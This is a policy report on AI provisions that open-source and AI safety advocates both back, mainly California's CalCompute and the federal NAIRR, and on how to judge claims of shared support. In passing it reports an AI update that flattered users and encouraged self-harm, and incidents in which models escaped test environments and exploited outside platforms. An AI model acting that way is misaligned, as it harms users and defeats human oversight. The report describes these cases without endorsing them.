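# AI policy provisions that both open-source and AI safety advocates support

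## The two groups, the four provisions and what counts as working together

Open-source AI advocates are organisations that campaign for the freedom to release, study and modify AI models. AI safety advocates are organisations that campaign mainly to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons or systems that escape human control. In the United States the two groups often oppose each other, because a rule that restricts dangerous models can also make it hard to publish harmless ones. Both have still backed public computing power for researchers, protection for employees who report dangers, and legal protection for outside researchers, and some in each group object to requiring developers to get a licence. People who draft or promote such measures therefore often claim that both groups support them. The claim is sometimes true, but "support" can mean anything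 from a favourable sentence in a letter to years of shared work.

### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for any input. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or let anyone download them, which makes the model open-weight. Most open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense. Meta's Llama models, for example, do not meet the standard in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and does not release the training code.

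The case for protecting open weights rests on what people can do with their own copy. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights, and a firm can run the model on sensitive data without sending that data to a third party. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that open weights let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect and compete with a few rich firms.

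The fear comes from the same copy, because its holder can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither see this nor take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. OpenAI restored the earlier version of its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

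How much extra danger this adds is disputed. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so the misuse risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They also found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely. In July 2024 the NTIA (2024), the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised the government to monitor open-weight models for risks but not to restrict those then available, which were weaker than today's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months.

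The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, repair a fault or switch the model off, but the developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control on release. A legal duty that depends on such control therefore burdens open release more, even if the bill's drafter did not intend this. Public computing, whistleblower protection and protection for researchers need not impose any such duty, which is probably a large part of why both groups can accept them.

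### Who belongs to each group

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, is the best-known open-source AI advocate. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish models, and EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that builds them. The two groups clashed in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill. In a letter about the bill, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) asked for changes to its "fundamental structure" so that it would not harm open-source developers. They objected to making a developer vouch for what others do with its model, since nobody expects the maker of a word processor to guarantee how customers will use it. Mozilla later told the governor that AI was consolidating in the hands of a few large companies and that the bill would add to this. The AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and research bodies, asked for a veto, arguing that the bill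 would increase reliance on proprietary systems.

On the safety side, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it aims to keep the United States ahead in AI while guarding against threats to national security. Its policy priorities include whistleblower protection, a registry of advanced chips, and know-your-customer duties for providers of advanced models. Encode, which also appears in legislative records as Encode Justice and Encode AI, wants the largest developers to be open about their safety practices. The Secure AI Project wants much the same. Its co-founder Thomas Woodside asked for "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure" in a release published by Encode AI (2025). The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

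Several organisations are harder to classify. This report groups organisations by what they campaign for, regardless of what they study or sell.

EleutherAI is the hardest case for this rule. It publishes open models and data, but it also develops safeguards meant to survive retraining and studies deception in models. It calls the technology "both highly promising and potentially dangerous", and most safety advocates would agree. But its stated purpose includes ensuring that a few companies are not the only ones able to study these models, and it sided with Mozilla in the dispute over SB 1047. It therefore counts here as an open-source AI advocate. If it counted as a member of both groups, a letter signed by EleutherAI alone would qualify as cooperation between them.

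Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including Hugging Face, NASA and several universities. Both companies stand to gain commercially from openness, so a letter from either alone counts as industry support. A statement from the Alliance counts as open-source advocacy, but only as one voice, because the Alliance's signature doesn't establish the position of individual members such as NASA. The distinction between industry and advocacy is imprecise, since Hugging Face is also a company and its business depends on people publishing models. It differs from Meta and IBM in degree, because it has campaigned for open release in general, alongside non-profits.

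Anthropic trains frontier models and talks about safety more than most companies do. In September 2025 it became the first large AI company to back SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic would have to obey the law itself, and it told legislators that the bill would formalise practices it already followed and hold its competitors to them. It counts as a developer, so its endorsement shows industry support.

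Two more organisations belong to neither group, though they turn up beside both. Economic Security California Action campaigns for an economy in which the gains from technology spread beyond a few corporations, and public computing is its main interest in AI bills. The Center for Democracy and Technology works on civil liberties online. It hosts a March 2024 letter from civil society groups and researchers on openness in AI, which Mozilla and its co-signers cited in their own letter. If either organisation signs alongside a safety group, the coalition is broader, but nothing follows about open-source AI advocates. (In California documents "CDT" usually means the state's Department of Technology, so a quick text search can mislead.)

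### The provisions and the two California bills

*Public compute* is computing power that a government funds or organises for researchers, small firms or public bodies. The main proposals are CalCompute, a cluster for California, and the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that would also supply data and tools.

*Whistleblower protection* forbids employers from punishing staff who report dangers or violations, and often gives staff a channel for reporting them. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this protection is especially important in AI because often only the people who helped create a model can recognise its risks.

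A *safe harbor* is a promise or rule that good-faith research will not lead to a lawsuit (a legal safe harbor) or to the loss of an account (a technical one). Without one, a company's measures against malicious users can also stop people who are testing its models for flaws.

*Rules for large developers without a licence* require the companies that train the most expensive models to publish safety plans or report accidents, but not to get an authority's permission before training or releasing a model. A licensing regime would require that permission, and critics expect it to favour established firms because they can best afford the process.

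Most of the argument over these ideas in California concerned two bills by State Senator Scott Wiener. One of them, SB 1047, would have required developers of powerful models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to put in place safeguards against critical harms. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), it would also have created a state oversight body and called for a public computing cluster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

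SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is narrower. It protects certain employees who report risks, sets up a body to plan CalCompute, and requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

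### A scale for claims of shared support

| Step | What proves it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel support | A dated statement from each group in favour of the same provision | General praise for "innovation" or "safety" |
| Co-signature | One letter with members of both groups beneath the same request | Two similar letters; a co-authored research paper |
| Joint campaign | Shared sponsorship, money, staff or planning over time | A single letter; a press release that thanks allies |
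| Enactment | The final statute, with the provision still in it | A vote in one chamber; an earlier draft |
| Funding and operation | An appropriation, and then people who use the programme or protection | A law that orders a plan or a study |

Parallel support, co-signature and joint campaign describe what the groups did, while enactment and operation describe what happened to the provision. Neither enactment nor operation requires the groups to have cooperated. A careful claim therefore states the two separately. For example, "a provision that both groups endorsed in their own letters and that is now law but has no funding" is more useful than "a consensus measure".

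Supporting a provision is also different from supporting the bill that contains it. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face applauded the CalCompute section of SB 1047 in the same letter in which they asked Wiener to rewrite the rest. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was among the organisations behind the bill. So in August 2024 there was parallel support for CalCompute, but not for SB 1047 as a whole.

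Groups that want to show a consensus often assemble it themselves from statements that others made separately. *The Elite Eight*, from the Center for AI Policy, a safety organisation, presents eight ideas as having broad stakeholder support and quotes such statements as evidence. In one of them, Google asks the federal government to identify dangerous capabilities and to work with industry on standards. Google may well mean it, but it did not agree to the Center's version of any idea by saying so. At best this is parallel support, and confirming even that requires reading the quoted documents.

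Joint research ranks lower on the scale than a co-signature. The paper by Casper and colleagues has co-authors from Hugging Face and from the Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister organisation. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Both are good evidence that people from the two camps can work together on technical questions. Neither counts as a co-signature, because neither contains a request to a legislature in the name of both organisations.

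A joint campaign is a stricter standard, and SB 53 provides an example. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes a "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener, itself, Encode and the Secure AI Project, and legislative records name the same three organisations as the bill's sponsors. Two are safety groups and one is an economic justice group; no open-source AI advocate was among the campaign's leaders. The release also mentions creating a public option for computing power, but SB 53 creates a consortium to design one, and only once the legislature appropriates money. Anyone relying on the release alone would therefore rank CalCompute a step too high.

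### How sponsors, supporters and letters work

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author. Its sponsor is usually an outside organisation that proposed the bill or helped draft it, and then works to get it passed. Bills often have several sponsors, and committee staff name them in the analysis they write before each hearing. Sponsorship is therefore good evidence of sustained effort, and joint sponsorship by members of both groups would be about the clearest sign of a joint campaign in the public record.

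Organisations that merely agree with a bill can register support by sending a letter to the committee, and staff then list them at the end of the analysis. The California State Assembly's *Position Letters* sets out an Assembly committee's rules, which require a letterhead, a clear position and the signature of someone authorised to state the organisation's official view. These requirements are the main reason to trust such a list over a press statement. A press office can describe a "broad coalition" and choose whom to quote, whereas each name on the committee's list should come from an organisation that submitted an official position on that specific bill.

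A sign-on letter, or coalition letter, is a single text that circulates among organisations for signature until a deadline. Encode AI (2025) published one for SB 53, dated 7 August 2025 and addressed to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It gives the bill number, the word "support" and the date of the bill version it supports, 17 July. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026) requires such a letter to also name a person responsible for each organisation's position. Staff may leave out any organisation without a named person.

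Some gaps in these lists matter a good deal here. That Senate committee does not list "support if amended", though it counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition. An open-source group that likes a bill's computing programme but wants the rest softened may therefore appear as an opponent or not at all. The Senate Human Services Committee lists neither kind of conditional position and requires a new letter after a substantial amendment, while the privacy committee keeps the old position until the organisation updates it. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) lists no supporters or opponents.

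The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published the last full list of advocates' positions on SB 53 for a hearing on 11 September 2025. The bill had last been amended six days earlier, and committee staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Encode appears three times under different names, so a raw count overstates the number of supporters. Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the AI Alliance are absent. They may have sent nothing, or something conditional, so their absence does not show that they opposed the bill, but the list cannot be cited as proof that both groups supported it.

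Settling such doubts requires the letters, which are hard to get. They are public records, but staff release them on request, one bill at a time. CalMatters (2026) reported that two bills to put them online stalled in 2026, although at least ten other state legislatures post theirs. Outsiders therefore depend on the staff's summaries, which Jerry Hill, a former state senator, told CalMatters (2026) were sometimes slanted. Testimony adds little. At the September hearing on SB 53, the chair allowed two witnesses per side, and everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

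In Congress, by contrast, the sponsor is the member who introduces a bill and the cosponsors are other members who add their names, so an outside organisation can endorse a bill but cannot sponsor it. Congressional committees do not routinely publish a list of registered supporters like California's. Organisations send letters to members or committee leaders and post them on their own sites, and a member may place a letter in the record of a hearing. Federal lobbying reports name the bills an organisation lobbied on but need not state which side it took. The best evidence of support for a federal bill is therefore usually the signed letter itself, with its date and full list of names. A sponsor's press release that announces endorsements is a reason to look for the letter.

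## CalCompute: writing a public computing programme into state law

California's legislature has voted twice to plan CalCompute, in SB 1047 and again in SB 53, but the state still owns no part of it. The safety groups behind both bills wanted it, Mozilla and its co-signers praised it in 2024, and even industry groups that wanted a veto of SB 1047 complained that its computing clause was too weak. Despite this support, CalCompute failed over funding, largely because of how the provision was drafted.

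### Why each group wants public compute

Anyone who wants to train or study a large model without owning the computers has to rent them, and few companies offer them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold two-thirds of the global cloud market, according to *What Is CalCompute?* by the UC CalCompute Coalition, a group of University of California students, alumni and faculty who campaign for the cluster. The Coalition also says that Microsoft gave OpenAI preferential access to computing power and that Amazon did the same for Anthropic, so a small developer may end up renting from the backer of a much larger competitor.

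Open-source AI advocates care most about this, because the freedom to study and modify a model is worth little to someone who cannot afford to run it. With a public cluster, a university group or a start-up could build and release an open model without first making a deal with one of these companies. They probably could not build a frontier model, which Encode and the other supporters of SB 53 say costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to train.

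In 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition added a political argument based on a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. In February the department told Anthropic to drop contract terms barring the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The Coalition concludes that a company's terms of use cannot protect the public, and that universities, public institutions and smaller developers should hold more of the computing power. The second conclusion is harder to accept than the first, because a state cluster for researchers would not have stopped the department from switching suppliers, though it could keep some Californian research from depending on the same few companies.

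AI safety advocates focus on a different shortage, that of computing power for safety research. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, useful safety research often requires work on cutting-edge models, which many researchers outside industry cannot afford to run. The Center offers such researchers free time on a cluster of 80 A100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip.

Independence also matters, because a tester who uses a company's machines depends on its goodwill. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack involving Hugging Face in which OpenAI's models took part. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, and worked with a model from the same family as those involved in the attack.

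A public cluster would have helped only a little in that case, because an outside tester can reach a closed model only through its developer, whatever computers the tester has. A tester with access to a public cluster can run an open-weight model without asking the developer's permission. The two groups' interests are closest on open-weight models, since open-source advocates want to build them outside the large companies and safety advocates want to test them there.

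The official reasons for CalCompute have alternated between these two cases. The August 2025 letter supporting SB 53, signed by safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, recommended the cluster for academics and start-ups and for research into "beneficial applications of AI". The letter's paragraph on CalCompute did not mention testing. The next month, an analysis from the California Legislature described a cluster that would support "AI research and safety testing". The statute mentions neither open models nor tests of dangerous ones. This made it easy for both groups to support and left open who would get to use the machines.

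### Where the purposes compete

When one user takes computing time on a shared cluster, others can't use it. A cluster the size of the Center for AI Safety's, with 80 chips, provides 1,920 chip-hours a day. A team that trains a model on all 80 chips for 30 days uses 57,600 chip-hours and leaves none for anyone else during that time. Safety tests are often shorter but harder to schedule, because a tester may have only a few weeks between receiving a model and its release. A larger cluster would ease the problem but not end it, because people who train models can nearly always use more chips.

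The two kinds of work also need different security. The California governor's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. An operator who hosts such tests will want a sealed-off part of the cluster, vetted users and some secrecy about results. People who build open models want light vetting, easy internet access and the right to publish. An operator can seal off one part for testing and keep the rest open, but someone has to decide how large each part is, and a bill that leaves this decision to the operator only postpones the dispute.

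### What the law requires

The CalCompute provision is section 11546.8 of the Government Code. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the section places the planning consortium within the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which coordinates state purchasing and information technology. The consortium must develop a framework for creating the cluster, and the framework must advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", at a minimum by fostering research that benefits the public and expanding access to computing power.

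The eventual cluster must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", staff to run it and staff to train its users. The consortium must also make reasonable efforts to place the cluster within the University of California (UC).

The consortium has 14 unpaid members:

| Seats | Who | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | UC, other academic research institutions and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
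| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 | Labour organisations whose workers are affected | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 | Stakeholder groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates | Senate Rules Committee |

The Secretary therefore fills a majority of the seats. No seats are reserved for start-ups, open-source developers or AI safety groups, though their people could qualify as experts or stakeholders. The UC CalCompute Coalition lists both AI safety and open-source development as suitable experience for an expert seat. Elsewhere, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider advice from "the open-source community", among others, when it reviews the law's definitions. A group that wants a say in who gets computing time should ask for a reserved seat while the bill can still be amended.

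GovOps must send the consortium's report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The report must survey California's existing computing facilities, estimate the cost of building and maintaining the cluster, and suggest funding sources. It must recommend a governing structure and rules of use, including a process for choosing users and projects. It must also describe any proposed partnerships with companies or other outside bodies, and show that they comply with the requirements on ownership and on UC. Finally, it must address the state's technology workforce and the role of current public employees. The consortium dissolves after the report is submitted, so no official body remains to argue for its recommendations.

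Under the final subsection, the whole section takes effect only once money is appropriated, in a budget act or another measure. Until then, there is no statutory consortium and, on a plain reading, no duty to report. Another subsection lets UC accept private donations to implement CalCompute, but the same condition applies to it, so the official programme could not start even if a donor offered to fund all of it.

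### How CalCompute ended up without money

CalCompute had shrunk before SB 1047 reached the governor. In August 2024 the internet trade association NetChoice (2024) and seven other organisations asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. One of their complaints was that CalCompute had become "a mere feasibility study" and might never be built. The description was fair, although they opposed the whole bill and had a motive to belittle it. The bill's digest on LegiPlex, a legislative tracking site, lists a consortium, a framework and a report due by 1 January 2026, all conditional on an appropriation.

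SB 53 repeated this arrangement with a later date. In March 2025, the bill consisted of the computing clause and whistleblower protection, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *CalCompute* (2025). By August it also included the rules for large developers, and it had to pass the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills cost. Its sponsors told the committee that the CalCompute provisions depended on an appropriation and so "do not cause additional state cost".

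That was true of passing the bill but not of carrying it out. According to a fiscal analysis from the California Legislature, GovOps would need money for planning, staff and research. GovOps could not break the costs down, and it expected to use contract workers because the deadline was short. Members' expenses might add between a few thousand dollars and the low tens of thousands. The analysis listed UC's possible cost of operating the cluster as unknown but potentially significant. The condition let legislators pass the bill without deciding what the cluster was worth, but it gave the writers of the next budget no reason to include it.

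The Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5's *Agenda* (2026) for 28 April contains no request to fund CalCompute. It does contain a request to implement SB 53, but this came from the Department of Technology, which has its own duties under the law, such as the yearly review of definitions. The department asked for one permanent position and $360,000 for temporary help. GovOps asked for $4 million a year for an education programme. The list of items in the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) also includes no request for CalCompute. Anyone searching for "SB 53" would find money in both documents and could easily credit it to the wrong provision.

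Daniel Romo, who directs the CalCompute Consortium, told StateScoop in *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) that a community group already working with GovOps decided to form the consortium itself after the May budget review left CalCompute out. "GovOps gave us their blessing," Romo said. The members include researchers from seven California universities, among them Stanford and the University of Southern California, and the group expects to deliver a report by 1 January.

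This consortium has the same name and deadline as the one in the statute, but not its legal standing. The agency's approval is not an appropriation, and the law has the Secretary, the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee choose the members. The consortium's means are also modest. A non-profit that also uses the name CalCompute and shares the consortium's website asked donors for $3,700 for language models to help write the report and $10,000 to rent computing power. In California's register of required reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists the framework as due from GovOps and shows no filing date. The volunteers may well produce a useful study, but the legislature will not be obliged to act on it.

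Better drafting could have prevented some of this. The bill could have let the consortium start at once, using donations or existing agency funds, and made only the cluster's construction depend on an appropriation. It could also have set the report's deadline at, for example, 12 months after the money became available, so that the report would not already be overdue when a late appropriation arrived. But starting the study at once would cost the state some money, and an appropriations committee can stop a bill for that reason. Sponsors who accept the appropriation condition anyway should secure a budget request for the following year.

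### Who may use it, for what, and who owns it

In its report, the consortium now has to answer the questions that the statute left open. The simplest rule on *users* would admit only academics, whom universities already vet. But the non-profit notes in its plan that researchers outside UC are already at a disadvantage, and a cluster inside UC could make this worse. Start-ups have the better claim if the aim is competition with large firms. However, the public would then subsidise private profit, and a successful start-up may sell itself to one of the companies that the cluster was supposed to offset. Public agencies and community groups often cannot afford commercial services, and some hold health or student records that they would rather keep on public machines. Most of them would run existing models every day, so they would need a dependable service more than a research cluster.

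The Coalition wants the law to reserve a minimum share of capacity for public-interest work, which it says includes university research, non-profits and small start-ups. It expects administrators to favour users who bring in revenue unless a statute stops them. The worry is reasonable, but a fixed percentage can leave chips idle when demand changes. A bill could instead name the purposes it protects, including open-model research and independent testing, and require the operator to publish how many computing hours each received every year.

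Rules about what the computing may be used for can lose the support of either group. Safety advocates will want some check on who is running what work, and the non-profit asks how to keep users from turning open-weight models against the public on its platform. If that check led to general suspicion of open-weight work, open-source AI advocates would have little reason to keep supporting the programme. The Coalition also proposes to log every allocation and open the log to public-records requests. This would expose favouritism, but it could also reveal an unfixed weakness that a tester had found. SB 53 already exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests, and a log could follow that precedent by showing the user, the purpose and the hours while keeping findings confidential.

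The statute is firmer on *ownership*, though it requires a "fully owned" platform without naming the owner. The Coalition takes this to mean public ownership. The alternative is to give researchers vouchers for commercial clouds. Vouchers could start within months, and the state would not be left with ageing chips. But most of the money would go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which defeats the open-source side's purpose. Renting is less of a problem for testers, unless they are testing a model made by the company that rents them the machines. A mixed design seems possible, because the law requires CalCompute to include, but "not be limited to", an owned platform. The state could own enough for steady use and rent more when demand peaks.

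UC may be a less certain host for CalCompute than the law implies. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reports that California's community colleges are asking the state for $21 million next year to build a more independent AI network, and that UC is considering something similar. These projects could become the core of CalCompute or compete with it for the same budget.

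### Who pays, and the surcharge proposal

Ordinary state funding suits a cluster with broad purposes because no single funder has a claim on it. But the state must approve that funding in every budget, and it did not do so in CalCompute's first. Donations would save taxpayers money, but the most likely large donors include the companies whose influence the cluster should reduce. Charging users provides a steadier income but drives away those who most need help.

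*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a GovOps report published on 16 November 2026, proposes another source of funding for CalCompute, a surcharge on the fees that developers would pay to independent verification organisations. These organisations assess AI models for safety, and under SB 813, a law of 2026, GovOps must by 1 January 2028 certify them. The report followed from the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued in September. StateScoop describes the plan as a publicly owned and operated CalCompute where independent researchers could test advanced systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks.

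The idea is attractive because those who create the need for testing would help pay for it. It also fits the report's wider proposal to make independent testing mandatory. If testing stayed voluntary, a surcharge would raise its price, and developers might buy less.

Raising enough money could be difficult. At a hypothetical rate of 10 per cent, developers would have to spend $100 million a year on verification to raise $10 million for the cluster. Little would come in until the state had certified some verifiers, but a cluster needs most of its money at the start, so California would probably have to lend or grant the first instalment.

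A surcharge doesn't remove the need for an appropriation either, but a drafter can deal with that in advance. Under a standing appropriation that runs to July 2027, California's Department of Technology can spend the fees paid by users of the state's public broadband network without a new vote each year. A similar clause for CalCompute would satisfy the "other measure" in section 11546.8, and the cluster would not have to compete for money every year. The purpose of the charge also matters, because under the state constitution a charge that exceeds the reasonable cost of regulating or serving those who pay it can count as a tax, which needs two-thirds of both houses. A charge that funds safety tests is easier to defend on that ground than one that funds start-ups.

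That legal pressure favours making CalCompute a testing facility, which is the version safety advocates have most reason to want. Open-source AI advocates could face two problems. Their projects would have a weaker claim on the machines, and because the governor's release refers to baseline standards for *all* AI developers, a non-profit that publishes open models might have to pay for both verification and the surcharge. An exemption for small and non-commercial developers would deal with the second problem. Dealing with the first would require a guaranteed share of capacity for general research, with funding from some other source.

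Romo supports the agency's recommendations, especially those on transparency and independent testing, but told StateScoop that oversight is "such a small aspect of what we're talking about". Romo thinks communities have a greater need for some sense of control over private companies and the technology those companies are building. Romo's consortium is therefore mapping which institutions and towns have computing capacity, which lack it and how they might share it. The agency and the consortium it approved both want a public cluster, but they would probably buy different machines and certainly admit different users.

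The proposal's prospects depend on a new governor. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Newsom's release leads with mandatory standards, third-party oversight, emergency shutdowns and limits on self-improving AI. Public compute is not among these leading items, which makes it easy to trade away.

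### New York's Empire AI

New York took a different approach with Empire AI, a $400 million consortium of universities with machines already in use. The UC CalCompute Coalition calls it the closest American counterpart to CalCompute. SB 53's supporters cited it in 2025 as the model for California, but their bill had no comparable sum attached. Building around universities also let New York decide early who the users would be, though the group is narrower than Romo would like because it leaves out community groups and start-ups. Empire AI has since joined the California consortium, so the people writing the framework can ask what its chips, power and staff have cost.

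## The National AI Research Resource: what federal public computing would provide

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the federal counterpart of CalCompute and is further along. Since January 2024, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run a pilot that gives researchers computing power, data and models. But no law requires NSF to continue it, and its budget for fiscal year 2026 was only $30 million. The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, after removing most of the text that safety advocates had reason to want.

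### From a task force to an operations centre

In a 2020 law, Congress created a task force to design a national research resource. After 18 months, the task force advised Congress to authorise the programme immediately, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter for NAIRR Authorization* (2023). Its January 2023 plan put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, most of it for computing and other resources.

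Congress did not follow the advice. The pilot came instead from an executive order President Biden issued in October 2023, and Axios (2024) reported that the pilot would last two years. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the programme continued, and his administration's AI Action Plan recommended an operations centre for it.

The pilot depends on computing time, data, models, licensed software and expertise donated by 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners (NSF, 2025, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). The private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). By September 2026, the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states with these resources (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening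 America’s AI Ecosystem*).

That month NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the operations centre, together with a supercomputing centre at the University of Texas. The operations centre will build a single website for users, train them and coordinate the donors. NSF's terms bar it from using the award to buy or operate the computers that researchers use. The $7 million a year therefore pays for staff and software, and the supply of chips still depends on other agencies and companies.

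NSF's yearly budget funds the pilot. Federal Budget IQ reports $30 million in the final agreement for 2026, about a third of 1 per cent of NSF's $8.75 billion. For 2027 the President requested $4 billion for the whole agency, and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). Kelley describes NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF, but that depends on the agency's intention to keep it, which may change if its budget falls by a fifth, as the subcommittee proposed.

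NSF funds related work outside NAIRR. In August 2026 it announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs, which will coordinate with NAIRR. It also put $75 million, alongside $77 million from Nvidia, into fully open models for science at the Allen Institute for AI. The Allen Institute grant may matter more to open-source AI advocates than the NAIRR pilot, because it pays directly for models that anyone can use.

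### The arguments the two groups made

Safety groups and other signatories made the safety argument in a letter to the leaders of Congress dated 21 November 2024, published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association. They warned of AI-powered fraud, hacking, terrorism and bioweapons, and of autonomous systems that do not do what people intend. They asked Congress to pass several bills before the session ended. They included the CREATE AI Act because it would give researchers "the computing power needed to analyze new AI models and understand their risks".

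As with CalCompute, this argument is strongest for open-weight models. It applies to closed models only when a developer donates model access to NAIRR.

The AI Alliance supports NAIRR on open-innovation grounds, arguing that it would let a wider range of people decide what to build and study. That range is now narrow, with companies producing more than 90 per cent of the notable models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked for 2025 (Klosowski, 2026, *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*). The Alliance links the programme to the NTIA's 2024 advice against restricting model weights, and says openness helps small and medium-sized firms compete. It also praises NAIRR for "secure and controlled access to powerful tools", wording that would also suit a safety group.

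The two groups support the same bill but would judge the programme differently. If all of NAIRR's computing time went to drug discovery at small colleges, the Alliance could call the programme a success, but the people who wrote to Congress about bioweapons could not.

### Where the CREATE AI Act stands

The version the 2024 letter supported passed committees in both chambers but lapsed when that Congress ended. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the current bill, H.R. 2385, on 26 March 2025. LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists 35 sponsors, 26 of them Democrats.

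The House Science Committee took up the bill on 25 June 2026 and voted 29 to 0 to send it to the full House. LegiScan's record showed no further action by early September. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, hoped for a House vote before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Unless both chambers pass the bill by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

A Senate bill, S. 4441, would also have NSF establish NAIRR within a year of enactment, according to Congress Docket. A House draft from June 2026 would do the same as part of a much broader AI law. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also let the federal government override state AI laws for three years. A safety group that worked for SB 53 could lose far more from the House draft than it gained from public computing.

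### What the committee changed

The committee replaced the whole text of H.R. 2385 before approving it. The summary from the House Science Committee says the replacement "makes conforming and technical changes". A comparison of the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) with the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) shows much larger differences:

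| Subject | As introduced, March 2025 | Committee's replacement, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | NSF must establish NAIRR within a year | NSF must establish it if the director finds the pilot successful; no deadline |
| Testing AI systems | One of four stated purposes | No longer a purpose, though "testbeds" remain on the list of resources |
| Computing for safety and similar work | A "significant percentage" every year, and priority when demand exceeds supply | No share and no priority |
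| Openness | An open-source software environment and an open commons for data, code and models | Guidelines to encourage open-source tools for administering NAIRR |
| Advice | Committees that include public interest groups | No such committees |
| Money | No sum | No sum |

Both groups lost something, but safety advocates lost more. In 2024 they argued that NAIRR would help people analyse new models, and the March 2025 text made this a duty. The replacement leaves this to NSF. One of NSF's goals for NAIRR is to "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust", so safety projects will probably still get computing time, but NSF can drop that goal without asking Congress.

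The lost share was weaker than it looked because the bill did not define "significant percentage" and also counted privacy, ethics and any other topic that showed a project to be in the public interest. An operator could have met the requirement without funding any tests for dangerous capabilities. A drafter who wants to restore it should set a minimum, such as 15 per cent, and list testing for severe risks separately.

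The March 2025 text required NAIRR's managers to set up a process to audit research for issues including safety and security. The replacement still requires NSF to review the resources that NAIRR offers, but it drops the audit of what users do with them. Open-source developers may welcome this change, because the audit would have meant more paperwork for small teams that build open models.

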